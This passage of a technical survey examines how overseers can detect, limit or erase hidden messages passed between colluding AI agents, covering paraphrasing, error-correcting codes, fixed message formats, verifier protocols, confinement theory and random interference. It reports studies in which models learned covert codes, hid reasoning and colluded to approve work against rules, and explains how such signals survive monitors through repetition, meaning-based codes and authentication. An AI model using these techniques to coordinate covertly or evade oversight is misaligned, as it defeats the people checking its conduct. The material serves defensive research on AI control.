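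A watermark's z-score is the number of standard deviations by which its signal exceeds the level expected in unmarked text. Rewriting reduced the average z-scores of the three text watermarks from between 3.5 and 8.2 to between 0.7 and 1.6. GPT-4 rated the rewritten texts slightly worse than the originals, by less than 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1.

A z-score of 1.6 is low enough to defeat a watermark, because the developer can no longer show convincingly that a single text is watermarked. Colluders can still communicate at that score by repeating a signal. If nine messages each carry the same hidden bit with an average z-score of 1.6, the combined score is 1.6 × √9 = 4.8, high enough for the receiver to read the bit with near certainty. An overseer therefore has to continue the walk for much longer than someone who only wants to remove a watermark.

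Later experiments suggest that this could take a very long time. In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) took two answers to the same prompt, ran the walk from one of them and used language models to judge which answer the result came from. If the walk had mixed, the models would have done no better than chance. They were right in all 4,555 tests, even after 1,000 changes to single words or 100 rewrites of the whole document.

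A sender who chose between the two answers would therefore have conveyed one bit every time to a receiver who knew both. The result also shows that hundreds of edits are not enough to reach the random draw that the theorem guarantees. It doesn't show that wording alone would have identified the answers, because they could also differ in content.

Harel-Canada and colleagues also tested the assumption about quality by comparing automatic judges' verdicts with human judgements on 795 edited texts. The best judge scored 77.4% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Mistakes accumulate over a long walk, because each wrongly accepted change becomes the starting point for the next.

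When a cheaper judge guided the edits, they removed the watermark from 26.1% of texts on average. After human reviewers excluded the texts that had become worse, the success rate was 10.5%. These averages cover three watermarks and seven ways of editing, and the results varied widely. Rewriting one sentence at a time removed one of the watermarks from 75% of texts, or 49% after review. Changing single words never removed the most robust watermark.

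Image sanitisers apply the same idea to pictures. They destroy data hidden in the exact colours of the pixels by making changes that a viewer would hardly notice. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly redrew small random squares of an image with another image model. After 100 accepted changes, the average evidence for two image watermarks had fallen from overwhelming to statistically insignificant, although one was close to the threshold (p = 0.059). A sanitiser has the same limit as a paraphraser because it does not remove a message hidden in what the picture shows.

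### Codes that tolerate some rewriting

Real paraphrasers leave some of the original choices in place, and colluders can exploit this with an error-correcting code, which spreads a message over many choices so that the receiver can recover it even if some of them change. Ordinary codes add regularities to do this, and an overseer might notice them.

Christ and Gunn's *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) describes codes without this weakness. An efficient program without the key cannot distinguish their output from a series of coin tosses. Under a cryptographic hardness assumption, language models can use these codes to hide undetectable messages that the receiver can still read if each encoded bit flips independently with any fixed probability below one half.

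*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) builds on such codes and explains why the text still looks honest. Each code bit shifts the odds of one choice in the text, and the shifts cancel out on average. If an honest agent would choose an option 90% of the time, a colluder chooses it every time when the bit is 1 and 80% of the time when the bit is 0. The bits look like coin tosses to readers without the key, so they see the option 90% of the time, just as they would from an honest agent.

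How much gets through depends on how thoroughly the paraphraser rewrites. Suppose a long text has 1,000 places where two words are equally likely. An ideal paraphraser redraws all of them, so each word differs from the original half the time and the receiver learns nothing. A paraphraser that redraws 80% of the words and leaves the rest alone changes only 40% of them. The capacity of each choice is then

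1 − H(0.4) ≈ 0.029 bits,

where H(0.4) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads 40% of the time. The 1,000 choices can therefore still carry up to 29 bits. The paraphraser has erased 97% of the capacity, but the colluders could still signal nine price caps.

These codes are consistent with the impossibility theorem for strong watermarks, because they guarantee that a message survives only up to a limited amount of damage, and a walk that mixes eventually exceeds that limit. The guarantee also assumes that errors are random and independent. A paraphraser that merges or reorders sentences causes a different kind of damage, because the receiver may no longer know which word corresponds to which bit.

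Still, error correction can work against some real paraphrasing. Motwani and colleagues cite work by Mikhail Baranchuk, one of their co-authors, who showed that perfectly secure schemes can be made to withstand simple paraphrasing of text and noise added to images. An overseer who uses a light paraphraser may therefore be unable to detect some hidden messages or fully erase them.

### Bits left per answer

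In 2023, Roger and Greenblatt measured how much hidden information survives paraphrasing. They were mainly concerned with a model that hides its reasoning from its operators, which amounts to sending hidden messages to itself.

Researchers first showed that a model can benefit from hiding information in its own text. They trained GPT-3.5 to agree with a user's politics, which it could infer only by identifying the presidential election the user was referring to. Models that had to answer right away agreed with the user 54% of the time, little better than guessing. Other models learned to begin with one of 18 bland introductory sentences, each of which stood for an election year, and to use it as a note to themselves. These models agreed with the user 80% of the time. Choosing the introduction at random didn't help, so the improvement came from the hidden information.

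To test paraphrasing, Roger and Greenblatt wrote programs that hid messages in answers to 256 general instructions and 254 mathematics questions. The programs could use language models and settings shared with the receiver, so they probably hid messages better than the models of the time would have on their own. GPT-4 wrote many of the answers and GPT-3.5 paraphrased them. The researchers chose a weaker paraphraser because a model that can read a hidden message might also pass it on.

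In almost every case, fewer than 2 hidden bits per answer survived rewriting, or about 3 bits per thousand characters. For comparison, Llama 2's answers to the general instructions averaged 783 bits of entropy. Choosing one of 18 introductions takes 4.2 bits, which is more than almost any method got through on average.

The estimate counts a message only if the receiver recovers all of it, so an average of 2 bits from 30-bit messages means that about one message in 15 arrived intact. Roger and Greenblatt acknowledge that this underestimates the true capacity, since it ignores partly damaged messages, which an error-correcting code could repair. Two other estimation methods gave similar results, but the schemes Roger and Greenblatt tested were simple.

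The loss in quality from paraphrasing depended on the task. Paraphrased solutions to mathematics questions kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5. On the general instructions, paraphrasing reduced performance by 8%, measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the answers to a reference answer.

One method got more through because the paraphraser couldn't tell the hidden message from legitimate content. The sender put it into an invented acronym or name, which a careful paraphraser preserves in case it is real. Suppose that the receiver and the paraphraser each recognise a hidden message of *n* bits with probability *q*, independently of each other. The message gets through when the receiver recognises it and the paraphraser doesn't, so the average is about

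*n* × *q* × (1 − *q*).

With 30 bits and *q* = 0.9, that is 2.7 bits per answer, even though the paraphraser catches nine messages out of ten. Roger and Greenblatt added a model that penalised suspicious answers. The sender avoided the penalty by checking its own answers and replacing the suspicious ones, and it still conveyed 2 bits on average.

Even a paraphraser that suspects a hidden message may be unable to remove it. If a program contains a large prime number for encryption, a weak model may not be able to generate another one. If two steps in a program could run in either order, their order might encode one bit of the message, but swapping them safely can require understanding the code deeply. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are now old models, and these results are weak evidence of how current ones would do. The difficulty depends mostly on how much more capable the strongest model in use is than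 the strongest one the overseer can trust. Roger and Greenblatt warn that if that gap is large, paraphrasing could reduce quality too much.

### Signals carried by the meaning

Anwar and colleagues tested what happens when the sender hides information in the meaning of a message. They trained a language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to summarise loan applications and, separately, to accept or reject an application after reading only its summary. In their artificial data, the correct decision depended entirely on whether the applicant was English or Welsh. The summaries did not mention nationality, and the financial details alone would have given the right decision only about 70% of the time.

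The model learned six codes for nationality, two based on formatting, two on wording and two on meaning. In one of the codes based on meaning, it interpreted the same education and job favourably in summaries for one nationality and unfavourably in summaries for the other. In the second, it raised concerns about Welsh applicants over matters that the application form did not ask about, such as credit history.

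An untrained copy of the model then paraphrased 1,000 summaries per code under each of two prompts. The instruction in the light prompt was to keep every detail and standardise the style. In the aggressive prompt, it was to disrupt any possible hidden channel in the formatting, word choice or sentence structure while preserving the content. Before the summaries were paraphrased, the receiver made the correct decision every time with all six codes. The table shows how often it did so afterwards.

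| Where the code was hidden | After light paraphrasing | After aggressive paraphrasing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formatting: capital or small letters in headings | 100% | 61% |
| Formatting: numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% |
| Wording: "employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Wording: active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% |
| Meaning: invented concerns | 100% | 95% |
| Meaning: favourable or unfavourable interpretation | 100% | 100% |

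Light paraphrasing eliminated only the code based on active and passive sentences. Even some trivial codes survived, partly because the paraphraser was prompted to preserve the structure of the text. Between 46% and 74% of pairs of neighbouring words were the same as in the original.

The aggressive prompt worked much better against codes hidden in formatting and wording, though some information can remain even when the receiver scores near 50%. With the "employment" or "job" code, the receiver was right only 38% of the time, so a receiver that reversed its decisions would have been right 62% of the time. But scores between 50% and 70% don't prove that a code survived, because a receiver could reach them from the financial details alone.

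Neither prompt did much against the codes based on meaning. Anwar and colleagues note that this follows from the definition of a paraphraser, which must preserve meaning and therefore any signal that is part of it. The bound by Motwani and colleagues only limits how much of the signal can survive this way, and in this experiment nearly all of it did.

The aggressive prompt also damaged the content it was supposed to preserve. A language model compared 600 original summaries with their paraphrases and found errors or omissions in 16% of the paraphrases, versus 3% for the light prompt. One paraphrase changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses of the same amount, and another changed 12 years to "a decade and a half".

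These errors favored the applicants. The researchers had a second model judge 2,000 ordinary summaries that contained no code. Aggressive paraphrasing reduced its overall accuracy only from 69% to 66%, but the share of bad applications it rejected fell from 67% to 59%, while the share of good ones it accepted rose from 71% to 74%. Vague language in the paraphrases had hidden some of the figures that counted against the applicants. An overseer that paraphrases agents' messages and checks only overall accuracy could bias honest business decisions without noticing.

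Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that they trained the model on codes they had designed, and that codes that emerge during ordinary training may be less distinct and easier to erase. They also acknowledge that loan summaries offer more ways to vary the meaning than a mathematical proof would. The results show that paraphrasing can fail, but not how often it would fail against codes that agents develop themselves.

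### Paraphrasing as a way to detect hidden messages

Some researchers also use paraphrasing to detect hidden information. According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic did this when evaluating its model Claude Opus 4.6. The method trains one copy of a simpler model on the original reasoning texts and another on paraphrased versions. If the second copy performs worse, the original wording may have contained useful hidden information.

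The result of the loan experiment is hard to interpret. If both copies perform equally well, there may have been no hidden message, or it may have survived paraphrasing. If the second copy performs worse, the paraphraser may have erased a hidden message or simply introduced errors. To prevent collusion, the overseer only has to decide whether the remaining capacity for hidden messages and the loss of quality are acceptable. It can decide this without knowing which explanation is correct.

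To make that decision, the overseer needs to test its paraphraser. Anwar and colleagues propose doing this with their steganographic gap between the intended receiver and a trusted agent without the code. In the loan experiment, the gap for the code based on favourable and unfavourable interpretations was 28 percentage points before paraphrasing and 30 after the aggressive version, so paraphrasing did not reduce it. The overseer can run this test only if it has access to, or can train, a receiver that knows the code.

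The same measure can also be used to train a paraphraser. Anwar and colleagues used a model that tracked a series of coin flips and wrote its reasoning in code words, with "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. They rewarded a small paraphraser for reducing the gap and penalised it if the receiver's answer changed, so it could not succeed by destroying the information. It learned instead to make the reasoning understandable to the trusted agent, which nearly eliminated the gap. A second paraphraser, trained without the reward for reducing it, did not achieve this.

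The hidden information still reached the receiver after the trained paraphraser rewrote the message, but an overseer could now read it too. If two purchasing agents were signalling a price cap, a compliance officer could see the cap in the rewritten message and block it.

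## Restricted vocabularies and fixed message formats

Paraphrasing does not remove signals hidden in a message's meaning. To stop these, an overseer can restrict what the agents can say. The freight agents could fill in a form instead of writing prose, with a short list of permitted values for the haulier, the dock time and every other field. The overseer can then calculate how many hidden bits a message could carry at most.

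### Counting the bits in a message

A choice among *N* options that all look acceptable carries at most log₂ *N* bits, and the bits from independent choices add up. Suppose an agent proposes a truck booking to its partner in free text and enters the same booking through a software tool.

| What the sender can choose | Options | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording | four synonyms in each of six places | 12 |
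| Order of the five details | 5! = 120 orders | 6.9 |
| Tool arguments | kilograms or tonnes, and two ways to write the date | 2 |
| Timing | any of eight minutes | 3 |
| Plan | three hauliers and two dock times, all equally good | 2.6 |

That makes 26.5 bits per turn, or 530 bits over 20 turns.

A fixed format leaves the agent only the choice of plan. The overseer's program writes the labels, puts the details in a standard order, converts weights and dates to one style, and sends the form at a set time. Timing is the hardest of these to standardise. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) tested a program that all of an agent's outgoing messages must pass through. Rounding the sending times left about a fifth of the timing channel open, while releasing messages at a constant rate closed it. With every defence switched on, the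 program also erased the messages that Metere had hidden in synonyms, field order and other features of the text. Metere built both the defences and the hiding methods, so the result is weak evidence about how the program would handle methods nobody thought to include.

*AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system that runs AI agents, also sends structured outputs in fixed-size blocks, so that their length carries no information. An agent can still signal by choosing among several legitimate outputs, so the design does not claim to close every channel. It aims to make the remaining channels slow enough to monitor.

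If *M* plans are acceptable in each turn, the fixed format leaves log₂ *M* bits per turn. With six plans and 20 turns, the total is

20 × log₂ 6 ≈ 51.7 bits.

The format removes 90% of the original capacity, but the colluders can still signal 17 price caps, each chosen from eight possible values. Metere points out that an agent can also signal by choosing whether to send a message. If the freight agent can skip a turn without arousing suspicion, silence is a seventh option and the total capacity rises to 20 × log₂ 7 ≈ 56.1 bits.

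### Breaking ties in public

The overseer can also remove the choice of plan by publishing a rule that decides between equally good plans. The rule could list the six plans alphabetically and pick one by a public die roll. If the die shows four, the sender must propose the fourth plan, and the overseer rejects anything else. Always picking the first plan would also work, but it would give all the business to one haulier. The roll has to be public because a sender that rolled in private could keep rolling until it got the number it needed.

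This does for plans what verifiable uniqueness does for cryptographic messages, but only if the overseer knows which plans are tied. Suppose the sender's production schedule rules out some plans, and the overseer can't see that schedule. The sender can then claim that only the second plan is feasible, and the receiver learns whatever that plan stands for, so the sender can again send all 2.6 bits.

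Agents usually need to communicate because one knows something that the other, and often the overseer, does not. Tie-breaking can remove arbitrary choices, but it can't verify that private information.

### Checking a message before it counts

Tailor (2026), in *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, builds these ideas into a protocol. The agent's model may generate whatever it likes, but its output joins the conversation only if a small program, the verifier, accepts it. The agent submits its text together with its tool calls, timing and other data. The verifier puts all of this into standard form and checks that

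- the sender used the current version of the rules,
- the random numbers are the public ones scheduled for this turn,
- the message continues the transcript as it stands, with no earlier message altered,
- the choice behind the message is on the permitted list,
- the labels, numbers and tool calls are in standard form, and
- a cryptographic proof, or a certificate from secure hardware, ties the message to the permitted computation.

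If any check fails, the verifier rejects the message with a standard reason code. The overseer has to trust the verifier but not the model that wrote the message.

Tailor proves an upper bound on how much the admitted transcript reveals about a hidden fact *S*, such as a price cap. Let *Z*ₜ be the choice behind the message in turn *t*. Then

I(S; transcript) ≤ Σ I(S; Zₜ) + Σ Rₜ,

where both sums run over all turns, and the information is measured given what the agents were allowed to share, the public random numbers and the earlier messages. The term *R*ₜ is an allowance for channels that the verifier doesn't fully close.

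The proof adds up the leakage turn by turn. Each admitted message is computed from permitted information, public random numbers, the choice *Z*ₜ and whatever passes through the unclosed channels. A computation can't add information about *S* that its inputs lack, so only *Z*ₜ and the unclosed channels can leak anything. The bound also holds for colluders who adapt each message to the previous ones.

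The allowance *R*ₜ covers timing, tool use, how text is split into tokens, and actions in the outside environment. The theorem assumes that the operator has declared enough for each of them. If tie-breaking removes all choice of plan and the operator declares 0.1 bits per turn for timing, the bound over 20 turns is 2 bits. But if the agents can distinguish eight sending times, they can exchange 3 bits per turn, or 60 bits in total, and the operator can't detect the error from the calculation. Every claim about total leakage therefore depends on these declarations, although the checks on format and transcript do not.

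Tailor also gives a lower bound, which explains why a standard format isn't enough. If the rules accept *M* plans in a turn and the colluders can use each of them equally often without errors, the choice leaks about log₂ *M* bits. A choice among *M* options can't carry more than that, although Tailor writes "more than" log₂ *M*.

### Leakage, usefulness and delay

Tailor measured leakage partly by decoder advantage. This is how much more often a program correctly guesses the hidden fact after reading the transcript than it would by always naming the most likely answer. In strictly controlled synthetic tests, the highest advantage was zero, the estimated leakage was 0.0636 bits, and the lowest usefulness score was 0.886. Metere notes that such leakage estimates come out too high on finite samples, so a small positive estimate can arise even when nothing leaks.

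The results were worse with two real language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, both small and open. The lowest usefulness score fell to 0.434. Decoder advantage was 0.024 for summarising but 0.345 for both planning and negotiation. This pattern fits the lower bound, since planning offers many acceptable answers.

Tailor compared simpler defences in a separate set of tests with open models:

| Defence | Decoder advantage | Usefulness | Tasks solved exactly |
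| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.315 | 0.705 | 62.5% |
| Auditing afterwards | 0.315 | 0.705 | 62.5% |
| Paraphrasing | 0.241 | 0.704 | 59.7% |
| Removing suspicious features | 0.181 | 0.800 | 74.8% |
| Fixed format only | 0.000 | 0.900 | 83.3% |

The fixed format did far better than paraphrasing, and the agents also solved more tasks with it. The decoders found no hidden signal in it, but that can't be a general result, because agents using a fixed format can still signal through their choice among acceptable plans. Either these tasks offered little choice or the decoders missed the signal.

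Tailor also used a program to search for better signalling strategies against the full protocol. The highest decoder advantage it found was 0.05, but the worst-case leakage was 2.585 bits, which is as much as a free choice among six plans can carry. A receiver with 2.585 bits of information about which of six equally likely facts is true would identify the fact every time, an advantage of 0.83 over guessing. The two figures therefore can't describe the same channel, so the low advantage is weak evidence that the protocol withstands determined colluders.

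Producing the proofs is slow. With a proof for every message, the median delay was 27.53 seconds per turn, or about nine minutes for a conversation of 20 turns. That may be acceptable for booking next week's trucks but not for agents that bargain in real time. Tailor also tested proving only every sixth message, which cut the median delay for messages without proofs to 0.327 milliseconds. Colluders who know which messages need a proof could break the rules in the rest, so an overseer that saves time this way should choose unpredictably which messages need one.

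An auditor can also demand evidence later for randomly chosen messages. If 10% of admitted messages broke the rules and the auditor checked 20 chosen independently, it would find no violations with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. This is still detection, but it is much easier than looking for hidden messages in prose, because the auditor only has to check whether a message followed a published rule and doesn't need to know what it secretly meant.

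### Lampson's confinement problem

Whether the freight agents' remaining 52 bits matter depends on what the agents can do with them. Computer security researchers have long treated a small leak as an acceptable compromise. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives confidential data to a service program written by someone else and wants to confine the program, so that it can return its results but can't pass the data to the program's owner. The customer has evidence of a wrong result, because the program returns it, but will generally never know if the program leaks the data.

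The bill could leak information because the owner also receives it. An amount of up to 10,000 euros, exact to the cent, can take a million values and carry about 20 bits. Rounding it to the nearest 100 euros reduces this to fewer than 7 bits. Lampson wrote that a suitably restricted form reduces this channel to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating it requires more far-reaching measures.

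He proposed masking, in which the customer determines everything the program sends through such channels. The customer would calculate the bill from published prices, and the service could only accept or refuse it. For the freight agents, the overseer's program would propose the booking and each agent could only agree or decline, which leaves each agent one bit per proposal. Where masking is impractical, the customer has to limit the channel's capacity instead.

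*Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) points out that capacity is a poor guide to small leaks. It describes a channel whose first bit takes one unit of time to send, the second two, the third four and so on. The channel's capacity is zero because its long-run rate falls towards zero, yet it delivers 4 bits without error in 15 units of time. The paper proposes that designers also specify the length of message that may leak, and how quickly and accurately it may do so. For short secrets, an overseer should therefore limit the total number of bits sent over the period that matters, as well as the rate.

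### One bit spent on the right fact

In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues that even a correct limit on the total number of bits leaked may not limit the harm. Lampson's service program was ordinary software, which wouldn't pick out the most damaging fact in a file over any other fragment. An AI agent can work out which fact would be most useful to its partner, and the partner can work out the same thing, so they don't need to use any bits to agree on the subject. Such a fact is a Schelling point, economists' term for an option people choose without discussion because it stands out to all of them. The message then only has to carry the fact's value, which takes one bit if the fact is yes-or-no.

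Suppose the two manufacturers, A and B, may both bid for a scarce lot of steel each month. A bids half the time, and its agent knows in advance whether it will. When A stays out, B can bid 100,000 euros less than usual and still win. If B bids low and A bids too, B loses the lot, which costs it 100,000 euros in lost production. Without knowing whether A will bid, B gains nothing on average by bidding low. If A's agent reliably sends one bit each month to tell B whether A will bid, B can bid low only when A stays out and gain 50,000 euros a month on average, at the supplier's expense. The choice among six freight plans can carry more than one bit.

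Researchers in quantitative information flow, who measure what systems leak, already knew that leaks of the same number of bits can do very different amounts of damage. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues) describes a system with 1,000 users, each with a random 10-bit password. A program leaks 10 bits by revealing one random user's password. An attacker's chance of guessing all 1,000 passwords rises only from 2^−10,000 to 2^−9,990, but an attacker who needs any one account goes from a one in 1,024 chance to certainty.

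In both cases the leak multiplied the attacker's chance by 2^10. Alvim and colleagues cite a general theorem behind this: a leak of *k* bits, measured by how much it helps someone guess a secret in one try, multiplies an attacker's expected gain by at most 2^*k*. If a price cap has eight equally likely values, one bit can therefore raise the chance of guessing it from 12.5% to at most 25%. This limits harm meaningfully only when blind guesses seldom succeed and wrong guesses carry no penalty, and the theorem doesn't cover negative gains. In the steel auction a wrong guess is expensive, so B's best plan without a signal is to bid normally, and the entire gain comes from a single bit.

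Schroeder de Witt acknowledges this earlier work and adds that the colluding agents choose which fact to leak, whereas the earlier models take the attacker's aims as given. He applies this to the confinement problem, where designers often treat a limit on leakage as a limit on damage.

### When a capacity limit does bound harm

According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on capacity supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of three conditions holds.

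**The sender isn't strategic.** An old billing program that happens to round amounts differently for different customers meets this condition because whatever it leaks is arbitrary, while an AI agent that plans how to raise its company's profit does not. Software and agents differ less than Schroeder de Witt suggests, since a dishonest programmer can also write a billing program to leak one damaging fact. But the programmer must know in advance which fact to look for, whereas an agent can discover it in the data.

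**The agents have too little in common to agree on which harmful fact to convey.** This may be true of two agents that meet only once and have no shared background that makes one secret stand out. It probably isn't true of agents built on similar language models, and agents that start without an agreement may develop one. Dineen and colleagues found that pairs of the strongest model they tested learned to convey a secret with four possible values by choosing among four equivalent summaries, with 95% accuracy compared with 25% by chance.

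**The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact.** Limiting capacity works well when causing harm requires leaking many bits. If A's secret is a 20,000-bit production recipe that is useless unless nearly complete, 52 bits reveal about a quarter of a percent of it. In the steel auction, the harmful fact has only one bit of entropy, so reducing the agents' capacity from 530 bits to 52 does not stop them from sharing it.

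Going just below the entropy isn't enough either. Suppose the overseer adds so much noise that B's agent receives only half a bit about A's plans each month. If the errors are equally likely in both directions, the signal is still right 89% of the time. Acting on it earns B an average of

½ × (0.89 × 100,000 − 0.11 × 100,000) = 39,000 euros a month,

or 78% of what it earned from a perfect signal. Even 0.0636 bits, the leakage that Tailor estimated in the strict tests, would be worth about 14,700 euros a month if it were real and concerned this fact. For small leaks the gain shrinks roughly with the square root of the leakage, so the overseer has to cut the leakage a hundredfold to cut the harm tenfold. Schroeder de Witt accordingly argues that for such facts the overseer must remove nearly all the information, and that reducing capacity can't achieve this while the channel stays useful.

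Schroeder de Witt doubts that a more capable overseer would restore the balance, because better monitoring still leaves the agents free to choose how to use their remaining bits. He adds that agents able to authenticate their hidden messages can defeat a common test, in which the overseer poses as a fellow colluder and waits for a reply. His argument is weaker against a fixed format with public tie-breaking, which removes choices without anyone having to interpret them. It is stronger when the message depends on private facts that the overseer can't check.

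### Limiting what the agents may do

If the damage comes from what the agents do with a hidden bit, an overseer can restrict their actions directly. Schroeder de Witt similarly concludes that a security argument has to show which coordinated actions remain possible and how much harm they could do.

*MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) restricts both the message and its later use. An application's developer supplies a finite list of possible messages for each purpose. A monitor discards those that wouldn't let the receiver do its job and sends the remaining message with the lowest estimated risk. For example, an agent arranging a meeting receives one feasible time instead of the user's full calendar. The pattern of appointments in the full calendar could reveal medical visits even with the reasons deleted. To address leaks that build up over many turns, the system can also refuse further messages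 once the total estimated risk reaches a limit.

In Xu and colleagues' system, each message carries enforceable terms about who may receive it, for what purpose and for how long, and whether anyone may forward, log or store it. Information derived from the message must carry terms at least as strict. The researchers compared this system with a second one that released the same text without such terms. Both delivered the message, but only the first blocked unauthorised forwarding, logging, permanent storage and retrieval after the message had expired.

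These terms protect against later misuse as long as all traffic passes through the monitor, but they don't stop a receiver from acting immediately on what it reads. If naming a particular haulier in a permitted message is code for A staying out of the auction, B's agent can lower its bid without forwarding or storing anything.

B's compliance officer could instead forbid its agent to bid more than 10,000 euros below a price set by a formula. A secret signal can then save B at most 10,000 euros when A stays out, or 5,000 euros a month on average, however many bits the agents exchange. The limit also applies if they collude without messages, and the officer doesn't have to detect anything or count every channel.

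The officer does have to foresee which actions could do damage, because a limit on prices won't stop the two companies from using the same bit to divide suppliers between them. The limit also restricts honest agents. An agent with a legitimate reason to bid 60,000 euros less now needs a person's approval, and a colluding agent can ask for the same approval with a false reason.

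## Randomised interventions in agents' communication

A limit on bids restricts honest agents as well as colluding ones. An overseer can instead interfere with messages at random. This can prevent collusion by replacing enough of what the sender chose that little hidden information gets through. The overseer can also test for collusion by changing a message and checking whether the receiver's behaviour changes more than the visible content warrants.

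### Replacing a signal with a coin flip

Suppose each freight message proposes a morning or an afternoon delivery, and the colluders use that choice to convey one hidden bit. With probability *q*, the overseer discards the choice and substitutes the result of a coin flip. The flip matches the original half the time, so the receiver gets the wrong bit with probability *q*/2. If only the overseer knows which messages it replaced, the capacity is

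1 − H(*q*/2) bits per message,

where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) is the coin entropy used earlier for imperfect paraphrasers. At *q* = 0.5, a quarter of the bits are wrong and H(0.25) is about 0.81. That leaves about 0.19 bits per message, or 19 bits over 100 messages.

| Messages replaced | Wrong bits | Hidden bits per 100 messages | Hidden bits if the receiver can spot replacements |
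| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5% | 71 | 90 |
| 50% | 25% | 19 | 50 |
| 90% | 45% | 0.7 | 10 |
| 100% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows why the overseer has to keep its coin flips secret. A receiver that can spot the replacements ignores them and trusts the rest. Replacements are easier to spot when each message can hide more than one bit, because a random replacement rarely fits the colluders' code. If a message can hide 12 bits in its synonyms and the overseer redraws all the synonyms in half of the messages, about 5 of the 12 bits survive on average, or 42% of the capacity, compared with 19% for a one-bit signal.

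The same noise disrupts honest agents' work. At *q* = 0.5, a quarter of honest deliveries arrive in the wrong half of the day. If each mistake costs 400 euros and a pair of companies exchanges 21 messages a month, the overseer costs that pair 2,100 euros a month. Any value of *q* that garbles the hidden bit also affects delivery times, because both depend on the same choice. When a choice doesn't matter to the honest task, such as which of two synonyms to use, the overseer should replace it every time.

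### How repetition recovers the signal

In the steel auction, one reliable bit a month about whether A will bid is worth 50,000 euros to B. If A's agent repeats that bit in all 21 messages and the overseer replaces half of them, B's agent can follow the majority and be right 99.4% of the time. B then earns 49,400 euros a month.

The overseer's intervention costs every honest pair 2,100 euros in delivery mistakes and costs the colluders 600 euros. Replacing 90% of the messages works better, but B's agent is still right 68% of the time and B still earns about 18,000 euros.

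The number of repetitions needed grows with the inverse square of the share of messages the overseer does not replace. For 99% accuracy, colluders need about 19 messages when the overseer replaces half of them and about 540 when it replaces 90%. Partial replacement therefore protects a short secret only if the overseer also limits how many messages the colluders can use to send it before it goes out of date. With a single message a month and *q* = 0.5, B's gain would fall to 25,000 euros.

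### Changing partners

An overseer can limit exposure by repeatedly changing which agents talk to each other. Suppose A and B belong to a freight pool of 20 companies, and the overseer draws the recipient of each message at random from the other 19. A's agent then reaches B's about once in 21 messages, and in a third of months it doesn't reach B's at all. This alone cuts B's average gain to 34,000 euros, and replacing half of the messages as well cuts it to about 18,000. However, the honest companies have to share trucks with partners whose routes may fit theirs less well.

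People use the same idea against collusion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) notes that collusion is easier when a small group interacts repeatedly, and that many agencies rotate staff so that overseers don't become too familiar with the firms they regulate.

Giving an AI agent a new partner may not be enough to end collusion. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of agents that checked each other's work. They were allowed to approve work only after receiving a complete log. The log was always too large for their channel, so they should have rejected the work every time, but the reward favoured approval and they learned to approve anyway. Cahyono saved 15 histories of this behaviour for each of three models, then replaced one agent in each pair with a fresh copy.

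Once the reward had stopped, the newcomers never approved anything, which ended the pairs' collusion, although the remaining colluders still approved work in 56% to 99% of their verdicts. While the reward continued, collusion usually returned. With Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, it re-formed within five episodes in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15 when both agents were new. The figures for GPT-6-Luna were 15 of 30 and 2 of 15, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash colluded in every run, whether one or both agents were new. Collusion also re-formed in 69 of 90 runs with newcomers built on a different model.

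The experiment is only indirect evidence about hidden messages, because these agents were bending a rule rather than using a secret code. A newcomer without the key can't read its partner's code. But two agents can establish a key without a prior shared secret, and *Who Else Is In?* (2026) found that agents can identify willing partners from clues in ordinary public discussion. Reshuffling therefore mainly delays collusion, and the delay is most useful when the secrets expire quickly.

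### Random delays and fresh draws

The overseer can disrupt signals in the timing of messages by adding random delays, but these have to be much longer than the timing differences that carry the signal. Suppose a sender conveys a bit by sending a message either at once or a minute later, and the overseer adds an exponentially distributed delay with a mean of *m* minutes. The receiver's advantage in telling the two cases apart is 1 − e^(−1/*m*). Reducing it to 0.1 takes an average delay of about nine and a half minutes.

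Sun and Xiao (2026) measured a similar ratio for another timing leak in *Where the Savings Go*. Servers that run language models can respond sooner when they have recently processed the same text for another customer, so an attacker can learn that someone else sent it. Cutting the attacker's advantage to 0.1 required average delays of 9 to 16 times this difference in response time.

Repetition helps colluders here too. Repeating the bit in 30 messages raises the receiver's advantage from 0.1 to about 0.96. Sending messages at a constant rate avoids this problem, and it closed the timing channel in Metere's tests.

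An overseer with access to the sender's model can also use it to generate a new answer. The provably secure schemes hide messages in the random draws that pick each word, so running the model on the same input with the overseer's own random numbers gives an equally good answer without the hidden message. This doesn't work if the agent has settled on a signal before it starts writing, because every new answer will then contain it. Asking the agent for several drafts and picking one at random doesn't work either, since the agent can put the same signal in all of them.

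### Choosing messages at random or on suspicion

Since every intervention has drawbacks, an overseer might prefer to intervene only when a message looks suspicious. In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) compared this approach with intervening on every message. They hid one to four bits in the choice of synonyms in each of 104 answers written by language models. Rewriting every answer stopped 103 of the hidden messages from arriving complete, while rewriting only the answers flagged by a detector set to raise few false alarms stopped one.

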